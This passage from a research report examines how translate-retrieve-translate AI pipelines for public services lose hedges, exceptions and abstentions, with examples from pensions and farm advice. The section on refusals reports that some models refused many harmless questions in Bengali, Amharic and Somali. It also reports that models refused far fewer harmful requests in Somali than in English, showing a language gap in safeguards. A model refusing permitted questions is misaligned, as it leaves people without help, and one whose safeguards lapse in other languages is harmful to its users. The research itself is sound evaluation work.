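P(intact) = s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄ × s₅

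For illustration, suppose the success rates are 0.95 for speech recognition, 0.97 for translating the question, 0.90 for retrieval, 0.95 for writing the answer and 0.97 for translating it back:

0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.76

Almost one answer in four is wrong, although no step fails more than one time in ten. A team can also use the model to decide what to improve. In this example, a perfect final translation would raise the overall success rate only to 0.79, while improving retrieval from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise it to 0.81.

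In practice, failures are not independent, because a strong accent or an unusual crop name can cause trouble at several steps for the same question. The share of answers that arrive intact could range from 74%, if no two failures affected the same question, to 90%, if all the other failures fell on questions where retrieval also failed. Farmers whose accents the recogniser handles badly may get most of the bad answers, which the average does not show.

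The result can be lower than 74% if a step works less well in the chain than it did alone. Collis and colleagues report that this happened with Gikuyu, a language spoken in Kenya. Some of the AIEP teams trained a speech recogniser on recordings of farmers, and it performed very well when tested alone, but the results were substantially poorer once they connected it to a translation model. One possible reason is that Gikuyu has no standard spelling and the recognisers did not always write the marks above "u" and "i" in the same way. The translations differed substantially depending on these marks.

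Later steps can also repair earlier mistakes. In one of Bao's tests, a second search slightly reduced the loss from misheard words, from 0.104 to 0.096 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the first set of passages sometimes contained the correct name. Meng and colleagues found that when the documents were in different languages, Gemma could not identify the linking fact, such as the actress's name, for 12% to 33% of the questions it had answered correctly. Translation models seem less likely to repair mistakes. In the round-trip tests, the stronger models often kept an awkward phrase from an earlier translation because they were instructed to translate faithfully.

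The experiment by Amiraz and colleagues allows a comparison of the product of the steps' success rates with real results. They measured each step only on questions where the previous steps had succeeded, so the product is the share of questions for which retrieval, final passage ranking and answer writing all worked, even if failures are correlated.

| Documents | Embedding model | Product of the three rates | Correct answers |
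|---|---|---|---|
| Laws | BGE-M3 | 58% | 60% |
| Laws | Multilingual-E5 | 46% | 50% |
| Travel pages | BGE-M3 | 76% | 80% |
| Travel pages | Multilingual-E5 | 63% | 68% |

The system gave slightly more correct answers than the product predicts. For the laws, it answered about 10% of the questions correctly even when the search had missed the answer, probably in part by using what the model had learned in training. An operator that wants every answer to come from its own documents should not count these answers as successes.

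## Whether hedges and exceptions survive

A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "may" or "in most cases", that limits how certain or general a claim is. An answer that drops a hedge can overstate its source even if it keeps every name and number intact. If a service turns "may qualify unless" into "qualifies", the user learns about the right scheme but not that the office might turn her down.

The table follows an invented pension rule through a pipeline that shortens its replies before reading them aloud. The Kannada texts appear in English.

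| Stage | Text | What this stage removed |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | A widow may qualify for up to 1,200 rupees a month if her income is below the state limit, unless she already receives another pension. | Nothing |
| English answer | A widow may receive 1,200 rupees a month if her income is below the state limit. | The cap ("up to") and the exception ("unless") |
| Kannada translation | A widow whose income is below the state limit receives 1,200 rupees a month. | The modal verb ("may") |
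| Audio version | Widows receive 1,200 rupees a month. | The condition ("if") |

The scheme and the amount are still correct in the final version, but without the exception, a widow who already has another pension could lose a day's wages travelling to apply. A program that compares names and numbers would pass every version. Back-translation could reveal the missing "may" but not the missing exception, because the English answer had already left it out.

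Exceptions are easy to lose because a sentence is still grammatical without them. The hedge "may" can also be misread because it can express either possibility or permission. A translator who reads "may receive" as permission could write "is entitled to receive", which turns a possibility into a right.

Duties can weaken in the same way. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that AI-generated text used words of obligation less often than contemporary human writing in every comparison. The paper studied text that models compose rather than translations, but the model in a pipeline also composes the English answer. "You must apply within 90 days" could become "you can apply within 90 days", and a widow might think the deadline is optional.

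### Languages mark certainty differently

A translation can keep every hedge and still differ from the original in how certain it sounds. In Japanese, a speaker normally cannot state another person's feelings as plain fact, so a correct translation of "My mother is cold" needs a form closer to "My mother seems cold", which adds a sign of uncertainty that the English lacks. *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar* (2025) had two models translate sentences of this kind 100 times each. Llama 3 very rarely added the "seems", and most of its translations were ungrammatical.

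How often writers hedge also varies by language. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews comparisons in which hedges were more common in English than in Malay texts about education, while English and Turkish speakers differed little overall. A Malay translation that keeps every English hedge might therefore sound unusually doubtful, although word counts don't measure how readers react.

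People also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) points out. A reader who takes "you might need your ration card" as real doubt rather than politeness may leave the card at home. Doctors face similar problems in person. *How Uncertainty Is Talked About in Language Discordant and Concordant Health Consultations* describes conversations in which it was unclear whether patients understood adverbs of uncertainty as the health professional intended.

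### Rewriting that makes claims sound surer

Most of the evidence on lost hedges comes from rewriting within English. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured certainty distortion, a change in how certain a claim sounds after a rewriting that was meant to preserve its meaning. If c is the certainty that a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change is

δ = c(rewritten text) − c(original text)

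The rate of certainty distortion is the share of texts for which δ is not zero. A positive δ means the claim now sounds more certain.

Scoring each text separately missed small changes, so the team had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two texts directly. The team did not tell it which text was the original, and had it judge each pair twice, once in each order. To check these verdicts, 129 people compared 240 pairs. They often disagreed, with an agreement score of about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts still had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.34 for a typical annotator. The measure is therefore useful for comparing rates over hundreds of texts, but its verdict on any single sentence could easily be wrong.

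Five models rewrote 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The table shows how often the certainty changed.

| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, rewritten as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
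| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

The highest figures, around 75%, come from an instruction to write like a newspaper, which encourages stronger verbs such as "discovered". The paraphrasing results are more relevant to a public service because that task doesn't require a change of tone. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge or similar phrase, so the rates there partly reflect that selection.

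Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Llama was an exception. It raised and lowered certainty about equally often in science, and in radiology it lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Tentative claims were affected most, with four of the five models making between half and three-quarters of the least certain scientific findings sound more certain.

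Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. When rewriting findings as news, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of them, fewer than Haiku did. The full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than the nano version, but lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it.

Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output repeatedly. For science texts, most of the change came in the first round. For radiology texts, the change kept growing, and the share of Claude Haiku's texts that sounded surer than the original rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five.

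Mohamed and colleagues found that less randomness helps to preserve facts, but when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness from paraphrasing, certainty distortion increased by 9% to 20%, mostly because more claims sounded more certain. A service that reduces randomness to protect its figures should also check whether its hedges survive.

All of these tests used only English, so applying their results to translation is an inference. The inference is fairly safe for the answer-writing step of a pipeline, which also uses only English. In a test closer to that task, models worked from 500 whole academic abstracts and raised the certainty of claims 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, though nobody has checked that version of the measure against human judgements. The inference is weaker for the translation step. A translator should follow the sentence closely, which may protect a hedge,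 but unlike a paraphraser, a translator also has to find an equivalent in the other language.

### When "possible" becomes definite

A doctor may order another scan after reading "possible pneumonia" but go straight to treatment after reading "pneumonia". In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model gpt-oss-120b keep this difference. The test used 1,200 English documents from hospital and pathology records. A program had found 9,184 medical findings in these documents, together with the phrases that expressed how certain the findings were.

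Each model summarised the documents for another clinician and rewrote them in plain language for patients. It did each task with a simple prompt, then with one that also told it to add nothing and preserve uncertain statements. The table gives the range across the three models, as a share of the findings they still mentioned.

| Task and prompt | Same degree of certainty | Phrase erased, finding stated as definite |
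|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician, simple prompt | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary for a clinician, stricter prompt | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Version for patients, simple prompt | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Version for patients, stricter prompt | 43–48% | 34–40% |

With the simple prompt, the versions for patients also mentioned only 33% to 48% of the original findings. Multiplying the two rates for each model shows that 11% to 18% of the findings reached the patient with the right degree of certainty. Some omissions may have been sensible, since a patient does not need every detail of a pathology report.

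These rates cover plain denials, such as "no" and "without", as well as hedges. Denials made up about 35% of the phrases, and losing one makes an absent disease appear present. The labels are also imperfect. Two of the researchers with medical backgrounds checked a sample and judged 82% of the program's findings and phrases correct.

The models seem to recognise uncertainty better than they preserve it. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini a short extract and asked how certain a finding was, it picked the right one of five levels 78% of the time. It had the most trouble with "possible", which it had to distinguish from neighbouring levels such as "probable". After an answer is written, a service could have a model compare its certainty with that of the source passage as a separate task.

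### How readers take a hedge

If the translation keeps the hedge, its effect still depends on how readers respond to it. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied both the certainty phrases that models produce and how far people rely on them.

For the first part, GPT-4o and two Llama models answered 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompt included examples with certainty phrases, because models rarely use them unprompted. Native or advanced speakers then rated GPT-4o's phrases as weak, moderate or strong. In Japanese, 59% were weak, such as "I think". Strong phrases made up 80% of the total in Mandarin, 53% in German and 42% in English. These differences broadly match how speakers of these languages write and talk.

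In the second part, 45 bilingual people per language saw difficult geography questions with the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. Each person did this in English and in French, German or Japanese, so each person's decisions could be compared across two languages. This part left out Mandarin, which had too few weak phrases.

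Japanese speakers were more likely to rely on an answer in Japanese than in English whenever it contained a certainty phrase, even a weak one. This is probably because hedges are so common in Japanese that readers notice them less. Translating "I think" into its usual Japanese equivalent may therefore weaken the warning, even if the translation is accurate.

Rathi and colleagues estimated the risk by multiplying how often people relied on strong phrases by how often GPT-4o was wrong when it used one.

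| Language | People relied on strong phrases | GPT-4o was wrong when using them | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 7% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 9% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 10% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 12% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from exam questions. All the participants knew English well, and people who depend on a translated answer may behave differently. People tend to rely on a plain statement, such as "The answer is...", even more than on one that expresses strong certainty, so a translation can increase reliance just by dropping "may".

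Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, measured how confident an AI's wording sounds to readers in seven languages. GPT-5 mini wrote answers with different degrees of confidence in each language. For 80 answers per language, between seven and ten native speakers gave the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to its answer. Italian and Hindi readers gave the least certain phrases higher probabilities than readers of most other languages did, and Japanese readers gave the most certain phrases lower ones.

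The Japanese result may not conflict with Rathi and colleagues' seemingly opposite finding, because the two studies asked different questions. A reader can think that an AI sounds only fairly sure and still decide not to look the answer up. The phrases also differed, because GPT-5 mini wrote them in each language separately. A higher rating in Hindi could mean that Hindi readers take hedges less seriously or that the Hindi phrases were stronger. Telling these apart would require testing careful translations of the same phrases.

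### Hedges that come from the model

A model can also add hedges that are not in the source. "The pension is probably 1,200 rupees" might mean that the government's website is vague or that the model has low confidence in its reading of the site.

Terranova and colleagues tested how well certainty phrases match a model's accuracy, using 23 versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. If a model is well calibrated, answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the models assigned internally to the options were the best calibrated. Certainty phrases were less well calibrated, and percentages the models stated were the worst. Averaged over all methods, calibration was best in English, though its lead over French was not statistically significant.

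Hedging phrases might still help if each model used them consistently in its own way. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's internal confidence by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the new answers contradicted the first. They calculated the average confidence behind each phrase and used it to predict the model's confidence when it used that phrase on other questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average error was 0.11 on questions from the same set and 0.26 on questions from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but its average confidence varied little from one phrase to another.

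A "probably" that a model adds is therefore weaker evidence than one that an official wrote. If the two look the same in Kannada, the user cannot tell whether the hedge came from the official or the model. A service could forbid the model to add hedges, or require it to put them in a separate sentence that attributes them to the service.

### Hedges before and after translation

Few studies have directly measured how current models translate hedges. *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation* (2020) tested how 11 systems of the time handled German modal verbs. The systems averaged 87% on present-tense forms but 53% on a form used for "could have" and "should have".

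A study announced by the Hong Kong Polytechnic University comes closer to a direct measurement. It compared GPT-4's translations of 50 Hong Kong court judgments with human translations and examined changes in modal expressions, including their strength. GPT-4 kept the basic patterns. This is mildly reassuring, though the model is now old. The overall patterns can also be similar even if individual sentences have changed, and a court order depends on its individual sentences.

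Machine translation can still introduce errors of negation or uncertainty into medical reports. In *Fluent but not fail-safe* (Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists checked German radiology reports that DeepL had translated into English and rated 65% of the translations good or excellent. The study also compared several translation systems on 30 of the reports. Errors of negation or uncertainty occurred, but less often than errors in terminology or abbreviations. The study counts negation and uncertainty together, so it gives no separate rate for lost hedges.

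German and English are also an easy pair to translate between. In Hindi translations of the concluding sections of 100 CT reports, clinicians still found omissions that affected diagnostic nuance even after the researchers improved the prompt, according to *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*.

Ordinary translation scores would not reliably catch these errors. Of the 30 reports that all eight radiologists read, 18 had translations that at least one radiologist considered poor or unusable. None of the automatic methods Seibold and colleagues tried separated those 18 from the rest significantly better than chance. Two language models did moderately well when a translation counted as faulty only if two radiologists agreed, but only eight reports met that definition.

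Missing qualifications have also turned up in Spanish answers about elections, but none of the studies above counted how often translation removes an "unless" or an "only if". A fairly simple experiment could measure this. Researchers could take about 1,000 English sentences from benefit rules and health advice, mark every hedge, condition and exception, and have several current models translate them into languages such as Kannada, Hindi and Japanese. For each marked item, bilingual reviewers would record whether the translation kept it, weakened it, strengthened it or dropped it. Human translators lose hedges too, so the reviewers would also assess professional translations, without knowing which translations came from a model.

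A second part would ask Kannada speakers who know no English what they would do after reading each answer, since the reviewers' counts would not show how the translations sound to the people who use them. Their decisions would be compared with those of English speakers who had read the original. If many more Kannada speakers than English speakers expected to receive the pension, the translation would have failed even where every "may" had a Kannada equivalent. Running the same sentences through a full pipeline and keeping the English answers would show whether more hedges and exceptions are lost in the writing step or the translation step.

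Existing tools could help researchers run the test on a larger scale. *ACES* (2022) contains German sentences, each with a good English translation and a faulty one with a changed or deleted modal verb, to test whether automatic scores are lower for the faulty one. The same method would work with a deleted "unless". *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions about certainty for a model that judges summaries, such as whether the summary drops a "may" or presents a tentative claim as settled. Researchers would first have to check the model's answers against the bilingual reviewers' in each language.

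### Stricter prompts and fixed phrases

Telling the model to preserve the degree of certainty in each finding helps only partly. Du and colleagues' stricter prompt improved every model on both tasks, but even the best result changed or omitted the degree of certainty in more than a third of the findings. The prompt also helped less with the versions for patients, who are least able to check them.

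Belem and colleagues added an instruction to preserve meaning, then one to invent nothing, then one to preserve certainty. With all three, the share of texts that sounded too certain or not certain enough fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty made increases and decreases about equally common. That removes the overall bias, but an individual reader can still get an answer that overstates or understates certainty.

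A service can instead use pre-approved phrases to express certainty. It chooses a few levels, such as "possible" and "likely", and has bilingual reviewers approve one phrase for each level in every language. The model picks a level and a program inserts the approved phrase. The model can still pick the wrong level, but translation can no longer change the level it picked. The set also needs a phrase for questions the sources do not answer.

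Several organisations already use fixed scales in English that tie words such as "likely" to probability ranges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the UN's climate panel and 60–90% at NATO. A service that translates documents from several organisations would have to track which organisation's definition applies to each use of the word.

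Readers do not necessarily follow such a scale. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that people's interpretations matched the climate panel's definitions poorly, and only slightly better when they could see the table of definitions. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, people in Scotland gave estimates for "likely" that ranged from below 10% to 100%, and ten of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. A service can use fixed phrases to be consistent, but it would still have to test them on its own users. Showing the numbers the words stand for might help, although Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such numerical guidelines.

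A probability scale also suits a forecast or a diagnosis better than a benefit rule. In the widow's case, "may qualify" means that the result depends on her income and on whether she has another pension, both of which she knows. It does not mean that she has a 70% chance of getting the pension. It would serve her better to list the rule's conditions and exceptions under fixed headings, such as "You can get this only if" and "You cannot get this if". Reviewers would need to approve the headings only once, and a program could check that the Kannada answer has as many entries as the source. The count would reveal a missing exception, but not an income limit changed from "below" to "above" in translation.

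## Whether refusals and missing answers survive

Fixed headings help only if the service has found a rule to put under them. Otherwise, the user may get one of three easily confused messages. A refusal means the service has classed the request as unsafe or out of bounds. An abstention means the available sources do not contain the answer, while a negative answer means they show that the answer is no.

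Suppose a widow who has remarried asks whether she can still get her pension, and none of the retrieved passages mentions remarriage. The English answer is "No information about pension entitlement was found in your case." A step that shortens replies for audio cuts this to "No pension entitlement was found in your case." The translation model then produces the Kannada for "You are not entitled to a pension." The widow gives up on a pension of 1,200 rupees a month, although no official has considered her case.

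Refusals can cause the same confusion. "We cannot help you with this pension" could mean that the service does not discuss pensions or that the widow does not qualify for one.

### When missing information becomes "no"

The language model can turn missing information into a negative answer before any translation takes place. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on English questions about the video game Minecraft. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 concerned features that appeared in the game's online encyclopaedia only after the team stopped collecting documents. One of these was how much protection copper horse armour gives. The armour exists and gives four points, but Qwen3 32B answered that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give none.

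The team calls this premise denial, which means rejecting something in the question as false without the knowledge to justify it. A benefits service could do the same when asked about a scheme the government launched last month, if its copy of the rules predates the scheme.

When given no documents, the models admitted on average that they didn't have the answer to 17.1% of the unanswerable questions, and this rose to 56.4% when they received five retrieved passages. Letting them search up to two more times lowered the figure to 46.4% and barely improved their accuracy on answerable questions. Neither larger nor newer models were significantly better at admitting that they didn't have an answer.

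### Refusals in English and in the user's language

Developers usually train and test safeguards in English first, so translating a question into English can trigger stronger safeguards. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) measured the difference between English and Somali by giving four open models 100 harmful requests from established safety tests in both languages. Dahir, a native Somali speaker, checked the translations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified most of the replies, and Dahir labelled the rest by hand. Dahir also tried 50 harmless Somali questions.

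| Model | Harmful requests refused, English | Harmful requests refused, Somali | Unclear replies to harmful requests, Somali | Harmless questions refused, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23 8B | 83% | 5% | 91% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 81% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 71% | 12% |

The models refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests in English and 5% to 60% in Somali. Most of the Somali replies that weren't refusals were incoherent, off-topic or in the wrong language, rather than harmful help. Dahir counted 30 Somali replies, out of 400, that engaged with the harmful request, and only nine of those were coherent passages in Somali. The models also did poorly on harmless Somali questions. Gemma answered 32% of them helpfully, and the other models each answered at most 2% helpfully.

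The study tested small models from 2024 that answered directly, so it did not test a translate-retrieve-translate pipeline. One person also translated the requests, checked the classifications and labelled the harmless replies. The results suggest, but do not prove, that a Somali service would refuse harmful requests more reliably if its model read them in English. A 2026 review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, describes similar evidence from content moderation, where translating text into English before classifying it worked better than using multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages.

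That advantage depends on how well the translation preserves the user's intent. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), models translated harmful requests from English into lower-resource languages, and another model classified 93.6% to 100% of the translations, depending on the language, as preserving the harmful intent. A pipeline translates the user's question in the opposite direction, and speech or dialect could make the intent harder to preserve.

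A mistranslation can also hide a danger from a service trying to help. If a mother writes that her child swallowed pesticide and "swallowed" is translated into English as "touched", the service might explain how to wash it off instead of directing her to emergency care.

The opposite mistake makes a harmless question look dangerous. Bengali farmers call the stem borer, a crop pest, "magra". If a translation model mistook the word for a person's name, a farmer's question would become "How do I kill Magra?" in English. A careful model would refuse to answer, and the farmer would not know why.

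Direct systems also refuse harmless questions. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a Llama model refused 20.8% of a set of harmless questions in Bengali and 25.0% in Amharic on safety grounds. After additional multilingual safety training, it refused 1.1% in Bengali and none in Amharic. Commercial models refused ordinary medical questions less often in *HealMed* (2026), which covers nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

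A user may also get a different type of reply in another language. In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) gave ten models the same 500 prompts in 12 South Asian languages. GPT-4o labelled each reply as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or a refusal. The label was the same in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. GPT-4o's labels agreed only moderately with human reviewers' labels, so some of this inconsistency may come from the labelling.

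### Questions the sources cannot answer

In *Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023), Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues introduced NoMIRACL, the starting point for multilingual tests of abstention. Native speakers of 18 languages wrote questions and judged whether any of up to ten retrieved Wikipedia passages helped to answer them. A model then had to reply that an answer was present or that it did not know. The team measured two kinds of mistake separately:

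false-answer rate = unanswerable questions the model claims to answer / all unanswerable questions

false-abstention rate = answerable questions on which the model abstains / all answerable questions

Mistral 7B's results in Thai and Swahili show why both rates are needed. The team used 250 questions of each kind in each language, so the percentages convert to the following counts.

| | Thai | Swahili |
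|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable, correctly abstained | 103 | 213 |
| Unanswerable, false answer | 147 (58.8%) | 37 (14.8%) |
| Answerable, recognised the answer | 216 | 106 |
| Answerable, false abstention | 34 (13.6%) | 144 (57.6%) |
| Correct overall | 319 of 500 | 319 of 500 |

Overall accuracy is 63.8% in both languages, but Thai speakers would often get an answer that the sources do not support, while Swahili speakers would often be told there was no answer when the service had already found one. A team that responded to the score by making the model more cautious would help Thai speakers but make the service even less useful to Swahili speakers.

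Part of the difference may arise because irrelevant passages are easier to recognise in languages with a small Wikipedia, as Thakur and colleagues suspect. Prompts also move the two rates in opposite directions. When the team asked Mistral to explain its reasoning, the average false-answer rate over all 18 languages fell from 40.0% to 30.3%, but the false-abstention rate rose from 25.5% to 33.8%.

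Refusals need to be measured on both harmful and harmless requests, because a higher refusal rate alone does not show that a model is safer. In Somali, Aya refused 5% of the harmful requests and 34% of the harmless questions.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they give false answers. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers from some English reading questions. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were almost equally accurate on the normal questions, but their false-answer rates differed by 42 percentage points.

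*More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), a multilingual successor to NoMIRACL, tests models on mathematics problems in English, French and Greek, some of them unsolvable. Models such as Gemma 4 recognised the unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages, but wrongly rejected more solvable ones in French and Greek. This depended on the prompt. With a standard prompt, the two Qwen3 models wrongly rejected fewer solvable problems in Greek than in English. *MKA* (2025) decides whether a model should abstain by translating the question into related languages and checking whether the model's answers agree.

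*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting closer to a public service, with 100 questions about Korean policy reports. A simple retrieval system abstained on all ten unanswerable questions, but also on 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each of three runs. In about half of these false abstentions, it had retrieved at least one passage with supporting evidence.

In its developers' own tests, MARO, a system of five language-model agents, never abstained outright. On seven to nine of the ten unanswerable questions, depending on the run, it acknowledged the gap and then offered related information. Such a reply may be useful to a policy researcher who reads all of it. It is riskier in a spoken service that shortens its answers, because if the acknowledgment is cut, the related information sounds like the answer.

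### A search tool that reports failure

Models answer when they should abstain partly because a search tool normally returns its closest matches even if none of them is useful. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens if the tool reports that it has found nothing reliable. They took 557 English questions and removed the passages that answered them from a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

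Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on an average of 24.4% of these questions when given the ordinary search results. Adding a low-confidence warning to the results raised this only to 29.2%. Replacing the results with a bare code raised it to 79.5%, and adding an explanation to the code raised it to 83.7%. Abstention was highest, at 92.5%, when the message also included an instruction to try a different query or answer "unknown".

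The search message had less effect on stronger models. Even with the most effective wording, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on only about 6% of the questions. They often answered from memory instead, sometimes correctly. A separate instruction in the system prompt, which sets general rules for the model, worked better but produced only 17.3% abstention. A benefits service that needs every answer to come from its own documents therefore cannot rely on the search message alone.

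The experiment also assumed a tool that always detects when the answer is missing. A more realistic checker, a language model that judged whether the passages supported an answer, reported failure on 61% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 71% in the other. It also reported failure on 28% and 36% of the answerable questions, respectively.

Translation could weaken the message, but this is an inference, since Chandradevan and colleagues did not test it. An ordinary pipeline can keep the message in English, the language its model reads, but some systems translate everything the search returns into the user's language before the model sees it. If "No reliable results were found" became "The results may not be reliable", the strong message would resemble the soft warning that barely changed the models' behaviour.

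### Codes instead of translated sentences

A service can avoid translating refusals and abstentions altogether. The model returns a short code with its answer, and a program reads the code before translation. If the code shows there is no answer to translate, the program discards the English text and sends a Kannada message that a bilingual reviewer has already approved. A pension service might use these codes and messages:

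| Code | Approved message, stored in Kannada |
|---|---|
| NOT_FOUND | We found no rule about your situation. You may still be able to get the pension. Please ask at the district office. |
| REFUSED | This service does not answer this kind of question. This is not a decision about your pension. |
| NOT_ELIGIBLE | The rules exclude you for the following reason: |
| NOT_UNDERSTOOD | We did not understand your question. Please ask it again in different words. |

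Only NOT_ELIGIBLE needs further text, because the user needs to know which rule excludes her. That text still has to be translated and, given the stakes, reviewed.

Researchers already use parts of this design. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in Indian languages, requires models to return an empty value when they lack the answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to return one fixed phrase, which software can detect by exact match. Some commercial models return refusals separately from their text. When Claude's safeguards stopped it from classifying 34 of Dahir's 800 replies, the software returned a refusal code, so Dahir knew which replies to label by hand.

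The alternative is to have software detect abstentions from a reply's wording, which it often gets wrong. The classifier in *FATHOMS-RAG* (2025) missed abstentions that used the phrase "the provided excerpt does not contain". In the Korean study, the automatic judge agreed with human reviewers on only 45 of 80 replies to unanswerable questions.

A code does not help if the model picks the wrong one. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 30 models either to answer a question or to return one of six codes for what was wrong with the question or the sources, such as missing or contradictory information. When the model should not have answered, the best model returned the right code 73.0% of the time on questions with a single source document. With several documents, the best result was 47.4%. GPT-4o rarely missed a problem in the single-document test, but it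 also declined over 60% of the questions it could have answered. The pension service's codes may be easier to tell apart, but nobody has tested them.

Confusing NOT_FOUND with NOT_ELIGIBLE would do the most harm, because the widow would receive a clear, approved message with the wrong meaning. The program could require the model to identify the passage that excludes her before accepting NOT_ELIGIBLE, and otherwise send the NOT_FOUND message. A reviewer or a second model would still have to confirm that the passage does exclude her.

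Some questions also need more than one code. If the widow asks how much the pension is and whether she can keep it after remarrying, the sources may cover only the amount. With a single code, the service would either leave out the amount or imply that it had answered both parts. The program can split the question, translate the answer about the amount, and add the approved NOT_FOUND message about remarriage.

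## What services for the public have shown

Operators of public services usually report how many questions they answer and how satisfied their users are. These figures matter, but they do not measure whether the answers are faithful to their sources. If a translation doubles the dose of a pesticide, a farmer who cannot read the English source may be satisfied with the answer until the crop is damaged.

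### Five farm advisory services in Kenya and Bihar

AIEP, the programme whose teams encountered the mushroom and paddy errors, produced five services between late 2023 and early 2025. The Gates Foundation funded it, and the German development agency GIZ ran it. Collis and colleagues describe how the services reach farmers.

| Team | How farmers reach the service | Particular feature |
|---|---|---|
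| dynAg, led by two international crop research institutes | App and phone line in Bihar | Removes background noise before speech recognition |
| FarmerChat, led by the non-profit Digital Green | Android app, after a start on Telegram | Relies on trained farm advisers to introduce it |
| Tech4Her, by DeHaat and Dalberg | Several channels | Aimed at women farmers and the advisers who serve them |
| Viamo and partners | Phone line in Kenya and Bihar | Can also search documents in Swahili |
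| Opportunity International, Safaricom DigiFarm and Gooey.ai | WhatsApp in Kenya | Grew out of a tool tested with 150 users in Malawi |

All five share Jugalbandi's basic design and add live data. In an example from Collis and colleagues, a bean farmer in Kenya's Embu County phones because the rains are late and asks in Swahili when to plant. The service recognises that her question concerns beans and depends on the weather, fetches a forecast, and combines it with planting advice from the document collection. She hears the answer in Swahili five to eight seconds after asking.

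The forecast makes the answer more useful but harder to check later, because a reviewer needs both the planting guide and the forecast as it was when she called.

The services process questions mostly in English, the language of most good, current farming information. Viamo and its partner Sahaj were an exception, with a multilingual search that could use Swahili material. Most teams collected from dozens to more than 100 sources, and staff had to read even the freely available ones to remove outdated or irrelevant advice.

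Slow answers were a constant problem. One team cut its average delay by a factor of 25, but farmers still waited almost ten seconds. No team could consistently answer spoken questions in under five seconds. An automatic translation check would lengthen the wait on the phone line, which Collis and colleagues found indispensable for reaching women and older farmers.

The services work in English, Swahili and Hindi. Speech recognition and translation for Gikuyu in Kenya and Bhojpuri in Bihar were often too poor to support a service, so farmers who speak only those languages have none.

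### What over 800 farmers could judge

In early 2025, the research company 60 Decibels surveyed over 800 farmers who used the five services, along with 20 farm advisers, according to BMZ Digital.Global's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. Women made up 38% of the farmers. The main result was a net promoter score, which comes from asking people how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend a service:

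net promoter score = % answering 9 or 10 − % answering 0 to 6
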